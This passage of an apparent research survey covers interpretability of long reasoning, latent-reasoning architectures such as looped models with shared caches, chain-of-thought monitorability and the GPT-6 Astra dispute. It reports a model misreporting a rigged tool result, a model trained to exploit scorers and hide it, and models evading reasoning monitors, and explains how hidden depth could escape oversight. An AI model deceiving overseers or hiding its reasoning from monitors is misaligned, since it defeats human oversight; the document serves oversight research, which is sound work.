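Attribution over long outputs becomes cheaper if researchers leave out features and calculate only how much each token depended on each earlier one. Suppose that 70% of the attribution for 20 goes to the written 27 and 30% to the 7. For the 27, 60% goes to the written 9 and 40% to the 3. For the 9, half goes to the 4 and half to the 5. Multiplying along each path gives the prompt's contributions to the final answer:

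- the 4 contributes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%;
- the 5 also contributes 21%;
- the 3 contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%;
- the 7 contributes 30%.

The same calculation works for any number of tokens. Let P hold the shares that generated tokens assign directly to the prompt, and let G hold the shares that they assign to one another. The total contributions are

R = P + GP + G²P + … = (I − G)⁻¹P,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a token can depend only on earlier ones.

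This takes far less work than interpreting 2,000 feature graphs, but it recovers only dependencies, not operations. The percentages could be the same if the model had added 3 instead of multiplying by 3. They also add up to 100% by design, so they can hide the losses that build up in a chain of feature graphs. The calculation also has no natural way to represent a token that makes the answer less likely, since a share cannot be negative.

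The number of token pairs becomes a problem in long contexts. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, each attention head computes about 50 million weights. Sparse tracing keeps only the strongest connections. Keeping 50 for each position would leave 500,000, or 1% of the total. A researcher could then block all the others and check whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, the remaining connections would be sufficient for that answer, but the researcher still wouldn't know what information they carry. The sparse trace might also miss a computation that relied on many weak connections.

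A strong connection also leaves open why the model looked there. A joined graph could show that a head took 27 from the position of the written result without showing how it picked that position over the others. The feature-pair method of Kamath and colleagues could help here, but it adds a lot of work. If a feature f has activation a_f and direction d_f, the score between positions i and j, apart from scaling and position encoding, is

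score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (W_Q d_f) · (W_K d_g),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position, that is a sum of 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. A large term might pair "needs the latest result" at position i with "is a result" at position j. Each of these features then needs an explanation too, so a full account of attention makes the joined graph larger. The short text about Aunt Sally was also a much easier case than a chain of thought with many results to choose from.

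### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

Another way to reduce the work is to choose which tokens to explain before building any graphs. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) combined two existing measures to do this in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*. They tested them on three open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 problems each in maths, code, logic and common sense.

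One measure looks for tokens whose activations carry information about the answer. For each token, the researchers calculate the statistical dependence between its final-layer activation and a vector that represents the correct answer. They select tokens whose value is unusually high for that problem, using a standard rule for outliers:

value > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that separate the lowest and highest quarters.

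The other measure estimates how many layers the network took to settle on a token. At each layer, the logit lens gives a provisional set of probabilities for the next token. A token counts as deep if these probabilities become and stay close to the final ones only in about the last 15% of layers.

On average, 82% of the answer-relevant tokens were also deep, ranging from 63% to 94% across models and subjects. Yauw and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens important to the reasoning also need a lot of computation. But the 82% should be compared with the share of all tokens that the depth measure selects, which they say is large. If 80% of all tokens were deep, about 80% of randomly chosen tokens would be deep too.

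The selected tokens also varied between runs. Yauw and colleagues generated three chains for each maths problem and divided the number of selected tokens common to all three by the number selected in any of them. The result was 0.28 for the larger Qwen model, 0.23 for the smaller one and 0.09 for the Llama model. Some of this variation may arise because their measure matches tokens by position, and the 57th token of one chain may not serve the same function as the 57th of another.

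This framework fails the test because it uses the correct answer to select the tokens. It could help researchers study solved maths problems, but an auditor looking for an unknown plan would have no answer vector to compare with. It also does not show how one selected token led to the next.

### The Jacobian lens

A readout that works at any position would let an auditor look for intermediate results without choosing a target first. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and a shorter article for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary entries. It first corrects for any differences in the directions that layers use to represent the same concept.

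To fit the lens, the researchers run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts. They measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position i would change the final layer at the same position and all later ones. If L is the last layer, the average of these effects is a matrix

J_ℓ = average over i, j ≥ i and texts of ∂x(j, L) / ∂x(i, ℓ),

and the readout is

scores(i, ℓ) = W_U · Norm( J_ℓ · x(i, ℓ) ).

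The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. The average includes later positions, so the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model write at some point, not only as the next token. Fitting requires no labels or correct answers.

A similar method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. The researchers found that it often showed that output instead of the intermediate steps, which makes it less useful for finding hidden reasoning.

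The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate values of a short calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the model used the values at these depths. Someone who read the lists without knowing the calculation could have found the intermediate numbers and their order, although the lists do not include the operations that connect them.

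To test whether models use the words that the lens displays, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. On 50 questions that each involved one unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

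The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", so the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. Swapping intermediate facts worked best in layers about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping answers. This suggests that the model used the fact to work out the answer.

The lens can also connect an early plan to words the model writes before carrying it out. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model ended the next line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

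The lens can miss information that a model is using. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how long the lines are. Across 11 passages, numbers almost never appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping numbers there did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer, in one example from 46 to 65. The model therefore used the same kind of information in two ways, and the lens detected only one. The researchers suggest that well-practised tasks can run without the representations that the lens detects. If so, the lens could miss a harmful habit that training has stored in the weights.

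Other limits make the method harder to use on long runs. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and the basic version covers only concepts with a single-token name. The researchers usually examined 25 layers, so a 2,000-token answer would produce 50,000 lists without any links between them. A swap can test a link only after someone suspects it. On the evidence so far, the lens can recover the values in a short calculation within one forward pass, but nobody has shown that it can recover a computation that runs through hundreds of generated tokens.

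### Describing activations in sentences

A thought such as "the user expects an odd number, but an even one earns more reward" is hard to express in single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to write whole descriptions instead. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

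If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report success as

explained share = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the rebuilt activation is no better than the average. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer writes discrete tokens, which block gradients, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow better reconstruction.

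Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, which gave an explained share of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. During training, the descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts the researchers knew, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

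The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text the model had just read, and these stayed about as frequent throughout training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The verbalizer loses little reward for a false detail like this if the detail helps the reconstructor produce something close to the right activation. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may draw inferences from the activation that the original model had not made. And because it was first trained on another model's guesses, it can write a plausible account in the right style even when the activation contains little information.

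Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and trusting claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules worked for statements about the text, which the researchers could check against the original. They could not check statements about the model's beliefs or intentions this way, so nobody knows whether the rules work equally well for those statements.

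### A computation on both sides of a tool call

The most relevant case for long runs comes from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had later returned to that result. The researchers then built an attribution graph for the reported answer. In this graph, features for numbers ending in 91 at positions in the original question influenced the answer more than the features for 92 at the tool's output. The researchers could therefore use the descriptions to form a hypothesis about a computation that had begun many tokens earlier, then confirm its main link with a graph for one well-chosen token. This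 takes much less computation than building a graph for every token.

The case also shows how reading a single description can mislead. The description at the token where the model misreported the tool's result referred to deception, but descriptions at the preceding tokens did not. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. An auditor who read only the description at the answer token might have concluded that the deception was planned.

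This comes closer than the other examples to recovering a computation across many tokens without an answer key. The researchers did not give the verbalizer the number 491 or ask whether the model had calculated it in advance. But they knew the correct sum and had arranged the conflict themselves, so they could easily recognise the relevant part of the description. The hidden work was also a single short calculation. The descriptions did not show how the model arrived at 491, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method cannot show which algorithm a model uses or how it combines information across layers.

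A separate test relied less on prior knowledge. The researchers gave an AI agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. With the descriptions and the ability to talk to the model, the agent could identify the model's motive without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into features, did not reliably help agents. The agent with descriptions succeeded at finding something unknown, but a motive that recurs in many answers is easier to find than the successive steps of one plan.

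The result also depended on the layer. A verbalizer trained just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring systems, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits that resulted from the motive. Each verbalizer covers a single layer and uses about 500 tokens to describe each token, so describing a 2,000-token answer at one layer would take about a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

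Reading only a sample of positions saves computation but can miss the relevant ones. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They found such signs in fewer responses than the number in which the model openly stated the suspicion. The statement was only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even descriptions of the tokens right next to it did not mention a test.

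## Models that pass hidden state from one token to the next

In an ordinary transformer, information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the tokens the model writes. Several newer designs pass hidden state back as well, which can make a model faster or more accurate. This also lets the model carry out a long chain of dependent steps without putting them into words, so overseers would have to read the hidden states instead.

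### Continuous thoughts, repeated layers and top-layer feedback

Coconut, a training method from 2024, replaces written reasoning with vectors. During a "latent" stretch, the software doesn't pick a token. It takes the top-layer state at one position and uses it as the input to the next. If L is the last layer, then

x(i+1, 0) = x(i, L),

whereas in an ordinary transformer x(i+1, 0) is the embedding of a token. Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts. A special marker opens the latent stretch, another closes it after a fixed number of thoughts, and the model then writes its answer in words. CODI, a related method from 2025, works the same way but sends each state through a small extra network first.

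Both methods train on written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces the steps one by one with continuous thoughts until no written steps are left. CODI trains one network both as a "teacher" that writes the steps and as a "student" that uses continuous thoughts, and training makes the student's activations just before the answer more like the teacher's. A model with six continuous thoughts can run about seven forward passes in a row without writing anything.

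Huginn, a research model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, instead runs the same block of layers several times at each position before it predicts a token. Engineers call this design recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Ten repeats of a four-layer block give the depth of 40 layers with the weights of four. Repeating layers does not in itself carry anything to the next token, so the hidden path grows with the number of repeats but hardly at all with the length of the text.

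A third design sends hidden state along with every written token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), published in August, computes the next input as

x(i+1, 0) = G( embedding of token i+1, x(i, L) ),

where G is a gated linear unit, a learned component that controls how much of each signal gets through. A reader still sees an ordinary chain of thought. But each token now travels with a long vector that the reader doesn't see, and the hidden path can grow by a whole forward pass per token.

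The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they reached equal or better accuracy with shorter written reasoning. Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read, though a better model might write less for reasons unrelated to passing hidden state. Training with feedback also takes extra passes through the network, so a standard model with the same total training compute might do as well. One of the researchers acknowledged in a public discussion that they lacked the computing power to work out how the design scales.

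This design also allows deeper chains of feedback than the model usually sees in pre-training. The researchers introduce feedback late in pre-training and use deeper chains in only a small fraction of passes. A model trained this way gets little direct practice at carrying a computation through hundreds of hidden states, although later reinforcement learning could provide it.

In all of these designs, the hidden states are harder to interpret than to recompute. An investigator who has the weights, the transcript and the settings, such as the number of repeats, can recompute them as long as the software adds no unrecorded randomness. With feedback between tokens, the investigator has to rerun the positions one after another instead of all at once.

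### How a shared cache adds depth

A looped model produces keys and values at every repeat, so its cache can become very large. Huginn's software can save memory by keeping a fixed number of slots for each token and reusing them. With k slots, repeat r reads and writes the slot whose number is the remainder after dividing r by k (r mod k).

With ten repeats and five slots, the first five repeats fill the slots. Repeat 6 then overwrites what repeat 1 stored, repeat 7 overwrites what repeat 2 stored, and so on, until only the keys and values from repeats 6 to 10 remain. When the next token begins its own repeat 1, it reads the slot for repeat 1, which now holds the previous token's keys and values from repeat 6. The model computed those from a state that had already been through five repeats. So the new token starts from five repeats of hidden work, adds five more by its own repeat 6, and stores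 the result in the same slot for the following token to read.

| Tokens generated | Longest chain with ten separate slots | Longest chain with five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 repeats | 10 repeats |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,005 |

For m repeats, k slots and n tokens, the longest chain is

m + (n − 1) × k × ⌊(m − 1)/k⌋

repeats, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If every repeat has its own slot, the second term is zero. With ten repeats and nine slots, repeat 10 overwrites repeat 1, and the chain grows by nine repeats per token. Saving a single slot is therefore enough to remove the limit.

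Geiping and colleagues describe the same effect in their paper on Huginn, where early repeats can attend to later repeats of previous tokens, which makes the computation deeper than the number of repeats. They introduced the sharing after training to save memory, so training never rewarded Huginn for using the extra depth.

With a shared cache, filler tokens such as a row of dots can add depth as well as breadth, so a model could in principle carry out a long serial calculation while writing only dots. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that long reasoning has to pass through text, but that argument depends on models having no such route.

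The extra depth appears only where the software processes tokens one after another. When it runs a whole prompt in parallel, all positions go through repeat 1 together, so there are no later repeats to read yet. Whether a looped model has a bounded hidden path therefore depends on the number of repeats, the caching rule and how the software runs the model.

### Do models need their continuous thoughts?

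Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with both Coconut and CODI. Each model had six continuous thoughts. The tasks were simple arithmetic word problems and two sets of logic puzzles in which the model infers from a list of statements whether something belongs to a category.

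Before trying to interpret the continuous thoughts, the researchers cut them short by inserting the closing marker early, then compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six thoughts. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no continuous thoughts. Models with a written chain of thought needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answers settled. The Coconut models therefore don't need continuous thoughts to get the right answer on these puzzles, although earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves such puzzles by exploring many paths in parallel in those thoughts. The models might still search while they read the prompt.

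Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with continuous thoughts, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic puzzles, direct answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of answers with continuous thoughts. The advantage that earlier work reported for continuous thoughts therefore probably came from the training.

On arithmetic, the models trained for a single mode needed at least some of their continuous thoughts. In the three-mode models, however, direct answers ranged from 5.9 points worse to 2.4 points better than answers with continuous thoughts, while answers with written reasoning were 3.5 to 29.3 points better. In models of this size, continuous thoughts have hardly shown their theoretical power in practice.

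### Recovering the steps of an arithmetic problem

In one of the arithmetic problems, someone solves three crossword puzzles at ten minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at five minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the thoughts of the Coconut version of GPT-2, the top-ranked token was 30 at one position, 40 at a later one, and 70 at a position after that.

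To check this across many problems, they wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, searching for each step's inputs among the ten highest-scoring tokens at earlier positions. A solution counts as found only if every step appears in a possible order. In some runs, the program could also use numbers from the question as inputs, since a model can read those directly.

| Model and type of answer | Thoughts alone | Thoughts plus numbers in the question |
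|---|---|---|
| Coconut with GPT-2, correct answers | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models, correct answers | 8–17% | 65–71% |
| All four models, wrong answers | – | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to unrelated problems | – | 2–8% |

The last row shows that the lists aren't long enough to contain just any solution. Three of the four models seem to store results but not the numbers used to compute them. The program also ignores operators, because plus and times signs rarely appeared in the models' thoughts.

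Since this check requires the correct solution, an auditor couldn't use it to discover an unknown one. The researchers therefore designed a second procedure that does without it:

1. Take the highest-scoring whole number at each thought as the result of a step.
2. List the operations that could produce that number from earlier results, nearby readings and numbers in the question.
3. For each candidate, change one of its inputs in the question, rerun the model and see whether the reading changes as the operation predicts. Do this three times.
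4. Join the confirmed steps backwards from the final answer.

If the reading is 30 and the candidate is 10 × 3, for example, changing the 3 to a 6 should change the reading to 60. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the procedure found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of the three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. It found solutions less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. With Coconut, the larger Llama model was harder to read than GPT-2, and its rate of confirmed solutions was up to 49 points lower. But the choice of model made little difference for CODI.

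This goes further than the methods for ordinary chains of thought because it recovers several steps, their order and their operations without an answer key. However, the computations are short, and the 460 test problems used only single-token numbers, with none repeated within a question. The checks also change the question and observe the reading, so they show that the reading depends on the right inputs but not that the model used it to reach the answer, a limit Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept. They add that the thoughts may be readable because the models learned from written solutions, and that models which acquire latent reasoning during pre-training could be much harder to decode.

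### Where CODI stops working step by step

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did test whether a model used its hidden results. They trained a three-layer CODI model on a calculation that has to run in order. It starts with the first input and repeatedly applies

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

With the inputs 4, 7 and 3, the model has to compute 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 and then 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which leaves 38 after subtracting 50. This two-hop problem has only one intermediate value, 29.

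The logit lens could read that value at all six continuous thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers then gave the model a wrong second input and patched in activations from a correct run. A patch at the opening marker after the second layer restored the right answer every time. Patches at the first thought restored it in about 80% of cases and patches at the second in about 70%, but patches at later thoughts never did. The later thoughts still contained the number, so reading it there would have given the correct value but overstated their part in the answer. The last input instead went almost straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value.

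With three hops, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more, up to the longest test of 31, only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan's explanation is that the calculation loses information about the early inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30. After several steps like this, the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs, so a model can do well without working through the early ones. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the other values had moved into a form that the lens and the probes can't detect.

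The researchers tested the idea by replacing 50 with a prime number. With a prime, multiplying by anything but zero never merges two values, so the whole history matters. The intermediate values were no longer readable, but accuracy also fell, which suggests that the model was not doing the full calculation in a hidden form. However, the model is tiny, and a larger one might manage it.

LOTUS, a larger looped model from June 2026, processes a group of latent positions in parallel and repeats its layers over them several times. At three billion parameters, it roughly matched written reasoning, which its developers believe no earlier latent method had done at that size, and it finished the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. The ordinary output step could translate its final latent states into the correct reasoning steps, and sometimes into valid alternatives. But LOTUS is trained to predict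 the tokens of a correct written solution at exactly those positions. Because this training pushes the states to be readable, their readability is little evidence about models trained only to get the right answer. LOTUS does show that developers can gain speed while using a training target that keeps hidden states close to words.

### DiffusionGemma and the meaning of "readable"

Google's DiffusionGemma starts each block of text as a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing the block from left to right. In every round, each position can use information from every other position, including later ones. When one canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another.

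Two things pass from one round to the next: the current tokens, and a vector for each position that summarises the model's other guesses. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, give the vectors as

S = softmax( logits / τ ) · W_E,

where τ is a temperature that controls how evenly probability spreads over the guesses and W_E is the table of token embeddings. Each vector is an average of embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model is 60% sure of "cat" and 40% sure of "dog", the vector lies between the two.

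The opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of operations without a readable step, depends on whether these vectors count as readable:

| Model, with a context of 256,000 tokens | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary sibling | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

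The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds, but in practice it stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly 7 to 10 times as deep as its sibling. The fixed test by Sheffield and colleagues classes weighted mixtures of tokens as unreadable, so it would give DiffusionGemma the high figure regardless of any experimental results. Engels and colleagues tried to settle the question by experiment.

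The researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when they kept only guesses with a probability above 3%, or only the eight likeliest guesses at each position. They then examined the remaining guesses on 800 real user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the guesses, even in the earliest rounds, matched or closely resembled a token that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it. With eight guesses per position, many late guesses had no such match. Most of these were probably noise, but the researchers can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

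These results make the lower figure reasonable, but they don't show that the vectors are equivalent to plain words. The test left the exact probabilities of the remaining guesses in place, and those probabilities can carry information. An auditor would also most want to examine the guesses that match nothing in the final text.

DiffusionGemma's text was about as useful to monitors as Gemma 4's in a set of standard tests. One of these tests measures whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a change to the prompt altered the model's behaviour. DiffusionGemma did this well even though it wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. However, its answers in these tests ran over many canvases, and between canvases it works like an ordinary model.

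Some of the model's reasoning was missing from the final text. The researchers asked for a sequence in which each number depends on the previous ones, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 on the canvas, used it to work out the next numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 therefore appears in earlier canvases but not in the finished answer. In another case, the model stated an answer of 9 at the start of its reply, completed the reasoning further on and then went back to change the 9 to an 8, so someone reading the reply from left to right would get the order of events wrong.

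An investigator can't recompute those canvases from the finished text, because the model starts from random tokens and draws new random tokens in every round. Developers would have to save the canvases, or the random draws, while the model runs. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on how Google built and trained this model. Its vectors stay close to word embeddings by design, and heavy training on outcomes alone could make the states of a similar model much harder to interpret.

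### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming flagship model, but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the network. OpenAI's researchers said that The Information had caused undue alarm and that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

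Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other critics were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected competitors to copy the technique and take it further.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks the architecture has had too much attention. He compares it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice and so behaves much like a 44-layer model. If a model loops a fixed number of times and keeps a separate cache for each repeat, his comparison holds, and the model has no more room for hidden reasoning than an ordinary network of the same depth. The comparison fails if late repeats feed into the early repeats of later tokens.

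OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't turn this into a number. It is also unclear from his wording whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, and how the model caches its repeats. In the example with ten repeats and five slots, the depth for one token seems modest, but the path through 1,000 tokens is 500 times as long. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way, but Pachocki's statement doesn't rule it out.

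OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought, according to the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), which Understanding AI quotes in *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. According to the card, Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes there. In an outside test that Understanding AI cites, Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of completing a reasoning task with no written reasoning. If the other model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

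These findings show that Astra can do more without writing, but they don't show why. Looping or training might be responsible, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

An informal benchmark called LatentMathBench is meant to isolate serial calculation. A model receives starting values for a few variables and a long list of instructions such as b = b − d or d = a + 1, and must give the final value of one variable. Written reasoning was switched off where possible, and a check confirmed that the models had used no reasoning tokens. The score is the number of instructions at which a model still succeeds half the time. Astra's score was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4.

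The author then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple list without doing every step. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, which makes guessing easier. Two new versions avoid this, one made of swaps and the other of addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation that can produce any value. All models did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The author claims only that the depth OpenAI reports is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing, not that Astra has been shown to have a hidden path between tokens.

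Even the corrected versions are imperfect measures of serial depth. A network can shorten a list of swaps by combining them in pairs. The version with addition, subtraction and the bitwise operation is harder to shorten, and its author considers it the best test. But all the instructions are in the prompt. If OpenAI's software processes prompts in parallel, as is common, a shared cache would add no depth while the model reads the instructions, and Astra's lead would need another explanation. The benchmark also has no results for Anthropic's latest models because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

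Pachocki promised to publish more about the architecture later. OpenAI's releases since then have concerned monitoring. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they mention that Tomek Korbak had been looking for the root cause of the drop in monitorability in "Astra-class" models. Korbak believes that he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI denies this and accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agrees that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry but gives no details of Astra's design.

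The trend has continued in GPT-6 Astra's successor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Redwood's proposal for reporting on architecture

Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this report with the EU's AI Office. But outside researchers don't necessarily learn anything about a model's design from a filing to a regulator.

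Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the first reports about Astra, asks each company to regularly publish the range of opaque serial depths across its "near-frontier" models. These are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public one of six months earlier. They include prototypes that never leave the company, since a design is easier to abandon before the company has built products on it.

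Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the designs. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims to the evaluator could be enough. Redwood treats depth as an incomplete measure of whether models can communicate through hidden states, so companies should also disclose whether their agents share parts of a cache or store memories as activations.

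Companies could also report how much a new design improves a model's scores overall and how much it improves them when the model isn't allowed to write out any reasoning. A design that mainly improved the scores without written reasoning would be a warning sign, even if its depth had hardly changed. This comparison would cover cases where training, rather than architecture, moves reasoning out of the text.

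Every six months or so, companies would also publish evidence from stress tests. In one kind of test, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitor checks its reasoning and actions. The testers begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to succeed. Without this training, the model might perform below its ability. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments.

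Finally, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy that states which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. These disclosures would reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies that. For a looped model, the published method would also have to include the caching rule and follow the path through a whole answer, because a depth figure for a single token would be the same with or without a shared cache.

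## Agents that store and compute outside the model

An agent is a language model together with software that runs the commands the model writes. A command might save a file, search the web or run a program, and its result comes back to the model as new tokens. Part of the work therefore happens outside the model, on an ordinary computer, and a result saved to a file can remain there long after the conversation that produced it.

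### A number that passes through a file

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its payments. On Monday, the agent reads an invoice for 240 euros and saves the number in a file. Overnight, a short script adds 20% sales tax and replaces the 240 with 288. On Tuesday, the agent opens the file in a new session and writes "The payment is 288 euros." The two sessions share no tokens and no KV cache, so the file is their only connection.

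An attribution graph for the 288 in Tuesday's reply leads back to the 288 that the model read from the file and stops there. If the model had written that number itself, a researcher could trace it further with another graph. But the script produced it by multiplying 240 by 1.2 outside the model, so even a complete understanding of the model would not include this step.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
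|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | How the model reads invoices and uses tools in general | The file, the 240 and the 288 |
| Activations from Monday's session | How the model picked out 240 as the amount to save | Everything after the session ended |
| Activations from Tuesday's session | How the model copied 288 into its reply | Where the 288 came from |
| The agent's tool log | The command that saved 240 and the one that read 288 | The overnight change, if the script ran on a schedule |
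| The file history | The change from 240 to 288 and its time | The program that made the change, unless the history includes it |
| The script | The multiplication by 1.2 | Whether this version ran that night |

If the agent wrote the script, a graph for the token "1.2" might explain why the agent chose to multiply by that rate. But the model may never have worked out that 240 × 1.2 is 288.

An investigator can still recompute the model's activations, since the transcript includes everything the tools returned, but this does not reproduce what happened outside the model. If someone deletes the script on Wednesday, or if the script looked up that night's tax rate on a website, the investigator can reproduce how the model copied the 288 but not how the script turned 240 into 288.

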